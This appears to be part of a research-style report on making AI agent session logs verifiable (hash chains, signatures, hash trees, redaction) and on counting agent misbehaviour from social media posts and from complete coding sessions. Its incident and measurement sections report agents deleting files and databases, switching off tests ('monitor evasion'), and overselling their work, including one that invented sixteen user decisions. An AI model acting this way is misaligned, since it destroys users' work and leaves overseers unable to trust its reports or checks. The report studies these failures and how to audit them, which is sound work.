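### A chain over three events

A hash of a whole log can show only that the file has changed, while a hash chain can show where. To build the chain, the software hashes each event's content together with the previous event's hash. The table shows a chain for the deletion of the `reports` folder, using invented four-character hashes.

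| Event | Content | Input to the hash | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Tidy the reports folder by moving its files into archive." | Event 1 | `7c1f` |
| 2 | `cp reports/* archive/; rm -r reports` | `7c1f` and event 2 | `a90d` |
| 3 | `cp: target 'archive/': No such file or directory` | `a90d` and event 3 | `3e52` |

Suppose the user shortens the command in event 2 to `rm -r reports`, so the agent appears to have deleted the folder without trying to copy anything. The edited event hashes to `58b4`, which doesn't match the stored `a90d`. If she replaces `a90d` with `58b4`, event 2 passes but event 3 fails, because its stored hash depends on `a90d`.

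She can repair that as well. The hashing method is public, so she can compute a new hash for event 3 and store it in place of `3e52`. In a log of 10,000 events, a program could do this for every later event almost instantly, so the chain gives no protection against a poster who can recompute it.

Her edit can be detected if someone else already holds `3e52`, because the edited chain ends in a different value, and she can't make it end in `3e52` without undoing the edit. Comparing the log's final value with `3e52` also reveals whether its last lines were removed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested a chained log and found that it revealed changes to entries but not the removal of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

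*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports tests of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. When the researchers edited or deleted an event but left the later hashes unchanged, the hash chain alone exposed the tampering at nine of the ten positions. It missed only the last event, which had no successor. When they instead built a second, internally consistent version of the log, as a poster could by recomputing the chain, the chain exposed none of the ten. Comparing the log with values they had deposited earlier on a public blockchain exposed all ten.

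The poster has to deposit the hash somewhere she doesn't control, because a hash on her own website is no use if she can replace it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that readers still have to trust a company that runs both its agent and the log meant to protect the agent's records. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests either storage that blocks overwriting or a transparency log, which is a public list that only accepts additions.

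A deposit also protects only the entries logged before it, and only against later edits. If the user edits the log at 10:45 and deposits the last hash at 11:00, the hash will match the forged log. Agent software could leave less time for such edits by depositing hashes automatically during the session. Even then, a forger could deposit hashes for two versions and later reveal only the version she preferred. Bindschaedler and colleagues number the deposits under each recorder's identity, so a second deposit with the same number would expose her unless she had made it under a new identity.

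### Who could sign a session

The value of a signature depends on what the signer was in a position to see.

| Signer | What a valid signature shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User | The key's holder signed this version | Whether any of it happened |
| Agent software on the user's computer | Something with the software's key produced the log | Whether the user changed the software or used its key herself |
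| Model provider | The provider vouches for this input and output | Whether the tool results in the input were true |
| Third party attesting to the network exchange | This text passed between the user and the provider | Whether the tool results were true, and what went over other connections |

Signatures by the agent software are the easiest to introduce, but the same software produces the record that needs checking. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the software driving the agent wrote the record. Human and AI examiners could often say what had gone wrong in a run, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records.

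*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a test in which researchers kept a separate log, outside the software, of what passed between the software and the model. Comparing the two logs in both directions showed what the software's own log had left out and what it had added. A hash chain over the software's log flagged none of 28 such omissions and fabrications, while comparison with the outside log flagged all 28.

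A provider's signature would make a posted session much stronger evidence. *AEX* (2026) proposes that a trusted issuer sign a statement linking each request sent to a model with the output returned. If another service changes the request or the output on the way, its signed record of the change becomes part of the proof. AEX doesn't claim to prove exactly which model produced the output.

A third party could help if the provider doesn't sign. The user can't prove what the provider sent by saving her encrypted connection, because both ends of an ordinary connection hold the same session keys, so she could have written the provider's half herself. Protocols such as TLSNotary split the user's keys between her and a notary, so that neither can forge the provider's messages alone. The notary can then attest to what the provider's server sent without necessarily reading all of it. But neither the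 notary nor the provider could detect a falsified tool result.

### Signed reasoning in current APIs

Some model APIs already sign parts of their output. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks, and Google adds signatures to the reasoning and function calls of Gemini 3. When a developer's software sends the signed output back in its next request, the provider can check that its own model produced it. Google rejects a request that lacks a required signature.

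*Beyond Training* describes this as "provider-authenticated continuity and integrity, not third-party-verifiable provenance". A reader with a posted log therefore can't check where a reasoning block came from without the provider. She could send the block to the provider from her own account to see whether the API accepts it. Acceptance would suggest the block was genuine, but a forger could have copied it from another session and put it next to an invented command. To rule that out, the reader would need to know which parts of the conversation the signature covered. Encrypted reasoning is no easier to check, because only the provider can decrypt it.

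### What verifiable logs cost

These protections add little computing time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* measured about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call, or roughly 0.02% of a one-second model call. Agent Flight Recorder added about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. *AuditWeave* (2026) chained about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. This took 93 times as long as adding them to an unprotected list, but still only about 22 microseconds per event.

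Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that making an outside deposit after every 100 events would cost $6,885 for 100,000 events on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the work each deposit required but assumed the prices. At one event a second, a forger would have at most 100 seconds to change an event before the next deposit. Most of the test sessions were synthetic, although the researchers also measured the delay on five real coding sessions with 38 events in total.

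Several groups are trying to standardise such records. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals a whole session with a signature and a trusted timestamp. Other proposals are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet:

- IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), from February, defines a signed format for sessions from different vendors' agents.
- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, has the agent's operator sign the records and an independent custodian keep the log.
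- Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes a chained receipt for each action, which an outside log can register to prevent the operator from showing different versions to different people.

These proposals have not been adopted as standards. A signature can't provide the "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" promised in IETF slides for the February draft, because software can sign a false record or leave an action out. Emirdag's independent custodian would make later changes harder to hide but would still depend on the operator to submit every action.

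### Unaltered but incomplete

Zhao distinguishes a log's integrity (its entries are unaltered) from its completeness (it contains every event). In an invented example, a firm claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, a separate system through which all external email must pass, records four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, its entry may have been dropped from the log, or a person may have used the agent's account.

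No amount of signing can close this gap. Suppose the agent sent two approved emails in March and logged both. Now suppose it also sent an unapproved third email and left it out of the log. The entries, signatures and deposited hashes are identical in both cases, but the firm's claim is true in one and false in the other. Someone who reads only these records therefore cannot tell whether the claim is true.

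Disproving the claim takes less evidence. One email is enough if the gateway shows that the agent sent it and a complete list of approvals has none for it.

The proof assumes that the agent and its operator may leave actions out but never invent any, and that outside records are accurate. The reader of a post can't assume this, because the poster may have invented the action.

### Secrets in full sessions

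Publishing the whole session would leave less room for omissions, but few users can do this safely because it may contain passwords, customer records and private code.

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) examined 230,935 stored sessions with a security agent and found many kinds of credentials. The most common pattern was a user pasting a whole settings file, including API keys, with a short request such as "continue the failed run". In 1,758 sessions (0.76%), users had pasted details of live systems, such as internal server names. Security work may involve more of this material than ordinary programming, so other users' rates may differ.

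Even outside agent sessions, people often publish secrets by accident. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP, the standard that connects models to tools, and 2,117 of those were valid.

Redaction software can remove some secrets automatically, typically by searching for known patterns such as the prefix of one company's keys or a line beginning `api_key=`. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a key that such a search could easily miss. A debugging command listed the programs running on a computer, and one entry contained an Azure OpenAI key as a fallback value inside a longer command. The key entered the session through a tool result, so checking the user's messages would not have found it either. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) also warns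 that existing detectors don't cover credentials that a program prints into the model's context.

Even a scanner with a low error rate can miss a secret in a long session. Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner has a 99% chance of catching each secret, independently of the others. In a session with 50 secrets, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. This risk grows with the length of the log. Customer data and private code are harder to catch than secrets because they follow no fixed pattern.

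A scanner can also remove too much. A Git commit identifier is a long string of letters and digits that looks like a key, and deleting it would take away a reference that readers could have looked up.

Any redaction changes the file's hash and invalidates a signature over the whole file. The reader can no longer tell whether the poster removed a password or rewrote a command. SlotGuard avoids part of this problem by replacing secrets with realistic substitutes before the text goes to the model provider. A log hashed or signed after that step would need fewer changes before publication, but readers could mistake unmarked substitutes for real values.

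### Withholding entries from a hash tree

A hash tree lets a publisher withhold some entries and prove that the others are unaltered. Suppose a log has four entries, A to D, and B contains a password. The publisher hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs:

```
left  = hash(hash(A) + hash(B))
right = hash(hash(C) + hash(D))
root  = hash(left + right)
```

She deposits the root with an outside party. Later she publishes A, C and D in full, but only the hash of B. A reader hashes the three visible entries, combines those hashes with the hash of B to compute a root, and compares it with the deposited one. If she has changed a single letter in A, C or D, the roots won't match.

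The same structure lets a publisher prove that one entry is in the log without revealing any others. In a tree of 1,024 entries, the hashes combine into 512 values, then 256, and so on, reaching the root after ten steps because 2^10 = 1,024. At each step the reader needs only the neighbouring hash, so the publisher supplies the entry and ten hashes, which take up 320 bytes with SHA-256. A log of about a million entries would need 20 hashes.

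Bindschaedler and colleagues combine such a tree with encryption. Each event has its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. *aiAuthZ* uses a chain that lets the operator erase the encrypted content of old entries. The chain still verifies because its hashes don't cover that content directly. A presentation of another IETF proposal describes removing one piece of an agent's reasoning that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the signed session.

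A hash doesn't hide short or predictable content. If a withheld entry contains a four-digit PIN and the rest is easy to guess, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. The same is true of an entry containing only "yes" or "no". To prevent this, the publisher should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and keep that value secret while withholding the entry. An attacker would then have to guess the random value as well as the PIN. Encrypting the content separately doesn't prevent guessing if the published hash was computed without the random value.

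Even with a correctly built tree, a redacted log can be misleading, because the user may have withheld the entry in which she ordered the deletion. The tree shows that an entry is missing and where it was, which a cropped screenshot might not, but it doesn't show whether that entry contained a password or the order to delete.

The publisher can reduce the doubt by hashing each part of an entry separately, so that she can withhold only the password in a command and show the rest. She could also publish all the user's messages and redact only tool results, though this won't work if a message contains a secret. In Agent Flight Recorder, the time and tool name stay readable even when the content is encrypted, so a reader at least knows what kind of action is hidden.

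### Confidential review

A user who can't publish a session could show all of it to someone both she and the public trust, such as a journalist or security researcher. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend that companies keep sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning or browser history, and give it to investigators on request.

A hash tree makes such a review more useful because the reviewer can compute the root from the complete session and confirm that it matches the deposited one. The public then knows that the reviewer saw the same session that the published entries came from. The reviewer can report whether any hidden entry contains a request for the deletion, without revealing a password or a customer's name.

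Reviewers should settle their questions before the review starts. Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule before examining any records, and to name the missing record whenever a claim is undecidable. For the `reports` folder, the reviewer could ask whether any message, instruction file or earlier session told the agent to delete anything. If the user supplied only one session and no instruction files, the reviewer should say that the question remains open.

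Confidential review reveals the secrets to another person, and the public has to accept that person's judgement. The reviewer also can't detect a careful forgery if all the records came from the user. A model provider is better placed to review them because it may have its own copy. According to the disclosure log for the Kiro transcript, Anthropic asked for the model version, the conversation hashes and steps to reproduce the behaviour, and Amazon passed the report to its product team. The log is Alejandro's own account and lists no public statement from either company. If either company confirmed that the transcript matched its records, that would be much stronger evidence than Alejandro's signature.

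## Counting incidents from posts and from complete sessions

Checking one posted incident properly can take days and the help of the company involved. Nobody can do that for thousands of posts, so anyone estimating how common agent incidents are has to accept weaker checks on each one. One method is to count posted incidents. Another is to count how many complete sessions in a large set contain misbehaviour.

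### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected posts on X from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A post qualified if it mentioned AI, included an image or a chat link, and contained a word that suggested scheming (such as "bypass") or alarm (such as "yikes"). A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including the text inside images, and scored each post from 0 to 9, with a score of at least 5 needed to count.

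| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts left after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

The 0.49% is a share of alarming-looking posts, not of agent sessions, so it is not a rate of misbehaviour. It also depends heavily on the scoring, in which a single model rejected more than 99% of the posts it scored.

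### What a score of 5 means

The score measures how strong and credible a post's evidence is of scheming or related behavior, such as an agent disobeying an instruction. Claude scored harm separately. The descriptions below are condensed.

| Score | Evidence required | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Some evidence, but an ordinary mistake is at least as likely | Not counted |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour, but incomplete evidence or unclear context | Not counted |
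| 5 | Scheming-related explanation more likely than an ordinary one, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility in some doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of limited misbehaviour | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert and strategic behaviour | 0 |

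Nearly three-quarters of the incidents have the minimum score. If Claude had been one point stricter throughout, the total would have been 182. The only score of 8 went to the matplotlib agent, although nobody has established whether its operator ordered the attack.

A screenshot can earn almost as high a score as a shared link. The rubric's description of a 7 lists a "detailed screenshot" beside a share link as verifiable evidence, and only the examples for a 9 omit screenshots. Claude's instructions say that a post with neither should get 0, while the rubric allows 2 for an unsupported claim. Both scores are too low to count, so the conflict makes little difference. However, at least one incident was counted without a transcript. It involved an agent that published malicious software packages, and the evidence was an email exchange.

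Claude also recorded the type of evidence in each post. The published results don't show how many of the 698 incidents rest on screenshots alone. With that number, readers could have made a second count of the incidents supported by links, where the text is much harder for a poster to alter.

### Removing duplicates

The 895 posts included 112 about Summer Yue's inbox. To count each incident only once, Shaffer Shane and colleagues first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were similar enough. Finally, they reviewed every group of three or more posts. They describe this review as manual, but their software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 for this step.

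The review made at least one visible mistake when it split a group of five posts about Replit into five separate incidents. According to the paper's summaries, two of these posts describe the deletion of a production database and two describe the later wiping of a codebase, so at least two of the five are repeats. The details of the deleted database match Jason Lemkin's case from July 2025, three months before the survey period began.

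A few errors like this hardly change a total of 698. But nobody reviewed the groups of two, and the count depends on the date of a post, which may be months after the event.

### Four risks and one reader

For each of their four ways in which a post can mislead, Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a safeguard.

| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Doctored screenshot | Claude filters out promotions, scams, memes and jokes, and judges whether the evidence is plausible |
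| False or exaggerated description | Claude marks a post down if the context is unclear or the user has probably misread the behaviour |
| Ordinary error presented as scheming | Claude assumes an ordinary error when in doubt |
| Experiment presented as everyday use | Claude labels experiments, and the count leaves them out |

All four safeguards are instructions to the same model, which sees only the post. They work best when the post contains enough information to classify it. An advertisement is usually easy to recognize, and a user who complains about a wrong answer has clearly met an ordinary error. The safeguards work badly for a staged incident if the poster has cropped out the leading prompt. The researchers looked into the background of some of the 698 incidents, but not all, and they suggest contacting posters where more certainty matters.

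### What the validation measured

To test the scoring, two experts applied the rubric to 52 posts. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement) / (squared disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts reached 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus, which was normally the average of their two scores.

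Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that 0.77 is higher than the agreement between the two experts. The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because it was measured against the experts' average, which is less erratic than either expert's scores alone. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a third expert as reliable as the first two would agree with their average at 0.70/√0.85, or about 0.76. So Claude did about as well as another expert would have. That is a good result for a model, but the researchers selected it using the same 52 posts, which tends to make its score slightly too high.

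Kappa is also a weak measure of agreement on the most important decision here, whether a post counts at all. That decision depends on the difference between a 4 and a 5, and 516 incidents are at that boundary. But because kappa squares the size of each disagreement, confusing a 4 with a 5 is penalized only a ninth as much as confusing a 4 with a 7.

Another weakness is that the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the mix was nothing like the real stream, in which about one screened post in 200 scores 5 or more. A test of this size also can't detect the error rates that matter in such a stream. Even if all 52 had been random irrelevant posts and Claude had rejected every one, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 5.6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, 183,420 posts would produce more than 10,000 false incidents. Only 895 posts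 passed, so the real rate must be far lower, but the test doesn't show how much lower.

Most importantly, the experts and the models judged the same text and images, so a good forgery would get a high score from all of them. Even a kappa of 1 would mean only that they agreed about what each post appeared to show, and all 52 could still be invented.

### How few fabrications would matter

A small rate of fabrication can have a large effect when researchers start with many posts and keep few. If 0.2% of the 183,420 screened posts were convincing fabrications that passed the scoring, they would make up about 367 of the 895 posts kept, or 41%. The 0.2% is only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real rate.

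Removing duplicates could increase the share of fabrications. A real incident that goes viral produces many posts that are then counted as one incident, whereas each forger probably invents a different story. If all 367 fabrications were different, they would make up 53% of the 698 incidents.

The monthly figures put some limit on the fabrication rate. In the first month, only about 0.2% of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If fabrications had made up a constant 0.2% of screened posts, they would have accounted for about 62 of that month's 65 incidents. It is hard to believe that so few were genuine, given how many agent failures companies and developers have confirmed. Either the true rate was lower than 0.2%, or fabrication became more common later. At 0.05%, fabrications would account for 92 of the 895 posts, or about 10%.

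Undercounting is probably the larger error. Many people who see an agent misbehave don't post about it, and employees often can't. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, which seems right. But undercounting doesn't make the reports they did count more reliable.

### The rise from 65 to 319

The number of incidents in the survey rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32.

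Shaffer Shane and colleagues answer doubts about authenticity by comparing their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report side effects of medicines to the regulator. Nobody can verify every report, but a sudden rise in reports about one drug is worth investigating. The comparison justifies using unverified reports for early warning. It is weaker on fabrication, because a dramatic post on X can bring its author millions of views, an incentive that patients filling in Yellow Cards don't have.

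Their other reply is that incidents grew faster than talk about AI. Screened posts rose only 1.7-fold, and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. This is a good answer to the simplest objection, that people were just posting more. It also helps against the fabrication problem, because if forgeries were a constant share of screened posts, they would have grown 1.7-fold too and couldn't have produced the rise. In a statistical model of the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month. When the model adjusts for the volume of both kinds of post, its published coefficient implies growth of about 27% a month.

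To read the trend as a change in how agents behave, though, a reader has to hold several other things constant:

posted incidents = sessions × share with an incident × share that users post × share that the method catches

Only the second factor describes the agents' behaviour. If people had run 2.5 times as many agent sessions by the end and had become twice as likely to post an incident, the count would have risen fivefold with no change in how the agents behaved. Neither baseline measures the number of agent sessions. A user who moves from a chatbot to a coding agent might post about AI no more than before, but now has a tool that can delete files.

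Users probably also became more willing to post. The matplotlib case and the case of Yue's inbox both occurred in the last month and were widely shared. After reading about them, a user whose agent had deleted a folder might post a screenshot, though he would have ignored the same deletion in October. Posts may also have included better evidence, which raises scores even if the incidents are no worse. Any of these changes could have contributed to the rise in the proportion of screened posts that scored at least 5, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

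Shaffer Shane and colleagues say much the same. They list more capable models, wider use of agents, and changes in reporting and in the models' tendencies as possible causes of the trend, and write that their method can't determine how prone a model is to scheme. The trend is good evidence that more people were publicly reporting such incidents with some kind of transcript.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue with a stricter standard, lists only 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The gap between 44 and 698 comes from how each project searched and what it accepted, and neither number measures how often agents do such things.

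### Starting from complete sessions

To estimate how often incidents happen, researchers need a collection that includes uneventful sessions. In 2026, the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce used such a collection for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Language models judged about 8,600 coding sessions, some from Transluce staff's own work and the rest from a public dataset called SWE-chat.

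*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of session transcripts from developers who install a tool from the company Entire.io. The tool saves each session's transcript alongside the code and links it to the resulting commits. If the project is public and its licence permits, software finds the transcripts and adds them to the dataset after removing personal details and passwords. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects.

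The developers start recording before they know how a session will go, so they don't select dramatic sessions. No cryptography stops them from editing a transcript before uploading it, but they have little reason to forge an incident and leave it unannounced among thousands of ordinary sessions.

Transluce looked for two behaviours. Overselling means the agent gives the user a better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports. Monitor evasion means the agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, for example by switching off a test. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product.

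One severe case shows why the whole session matters. A planning tool was supposed to ask the user a series of questions, but it was broken and returned an empty answer all sixteen times. The agent made up a choice for each question, recorded the choices in a file as the user's decisions, and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from. A screenshot of the summary would have looked like good work, because the evidence that the agent made up the answers is in the empty tool results.

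### How Transluce checked its judges

Transluce's staff drafted the rubrics with help from Claude Fable and revised them by hand. They tried each rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge, Claude Opus 5, had flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled themselves. They used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to argue for an innocent explanation of each severe case and decide whether to overturn the verdict. The staff then reviewed disagreements between the two models and adjusted the rubrics.

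These checks focus on false alarms, which is sensible when the behaviour is rare, because if a judge wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, about half of a 2% rate would be false. Transluce doesn't report an agreement figure like the survey's 0.77, but its own sessions can serve as a rough substitute. In roughly 3,600 sessions, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 0.0% and severe overselling in 0.1%. A judge with a 1% false alarm rate would have flagged about 36 sessions. The comparison is imperfect because a session with no review rules gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake.

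Missed cases are more likely. The researchers found lies by omission hard to detect, because finding one requires checking a whole session for something the agent should have done or mentioned. They also marked a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it.

### What the denominator adds

Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the 4,990 SWE-chat sessions it judged for it (about 95 sessions), and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 (about 86). These counts are much smaller than the 698 incidents collected from posts, but they are more informative about frequency because the number of sessions judged is known. The 698 posted incidents might have come from a million agent sessions, a rate of 0.07%, or from a billion, a rate a thousand times lower.

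A known denominator also lets readers see when a rate doesn't apply to them. Transluce's conclusion gives 1.9% and 1.8% as rates for all 8,600 transcripts, but its results by source show that they are the rates for SWE-chat alone. Including Transluce's own sessions would lower both to about 1.1%. The difference between the sources is far too large to be due to chance. The two groups probably gave their agents different tasks and rules. Comparisons between models need the same caution, and Transluce warns against them because each model worked on different tasks.

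One user's sessions account for almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases in SWE-chat. Without them, the rate would be around 1%. The sessions plainly aren't independent, so the usual margin of error for 95 cases in 4,990 sessions, about 0.4 percentage points either way, isn't reliable here.

That user may have given the agent more rules to break, since his sessions contained explicit instructions for code review. Many sessions had no check for an agent to evade. The number of sessions with a check would be a more useful denominator, and the rate among those must be higher than 1.9%.

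The choice of numerator makes an even bigger difference. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and identifies misalignment by finding where the developer objected. It counts 16,118 episodes, or about 78 per 100 sessions. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted or pushed back on about half of their prompts. Most such objections are ordinary corrections, such as pointing out a feature the agent overlooked. Counting objections also misses problems the user didn't notice, whereas Transluce's judges could find an invented test result that nobody had questioned.

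### Who volunteers, and what goes missing

The people in SWE-chat are early users of a new tool who work on public code and agreed to share their sessions, so companies' private projects are absent. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. A rate from one release also may not hold for the next. Between the April and September 2026 releases, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44% to 59%.

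Even a complete transcript can be wrong about who wrote what. *RealSWE* (2026) examined the first user request in each of 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and found that more than half were text from an agent or wrapping added by a tool, recorded as the user's. This could matter for monitor evasion, because Transluce's rubric doesn't count skipping a check as evasion if the user authorised it. A judge that mistakes a tool's text for the user's permission would miss a real case.

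The most serious gap is in sessions that went badly. The transcripts enter the dataset along with commits, so if a developer gives up and discards the agent's work, the session may never appear. Baumann and colleagues calculate that their average success score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100 if these missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero.

The same reasoning applies to misbehaviour. Suppose that one session in ten is missing and that 10% of the missing ones contained severe monitor evasion. The overall rate would be 0.9 × 1.9% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 2.7%.

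The loss of sessions could be much greater for destructive incidents. The agent that reportedly deleted 48,218 files also destroyed most of the project's Git data, which may leave nothing to commit. In such a case, a post like the developer's on Reddit would still exist, but the session would probably be missing from a dataset like SWE-chat.
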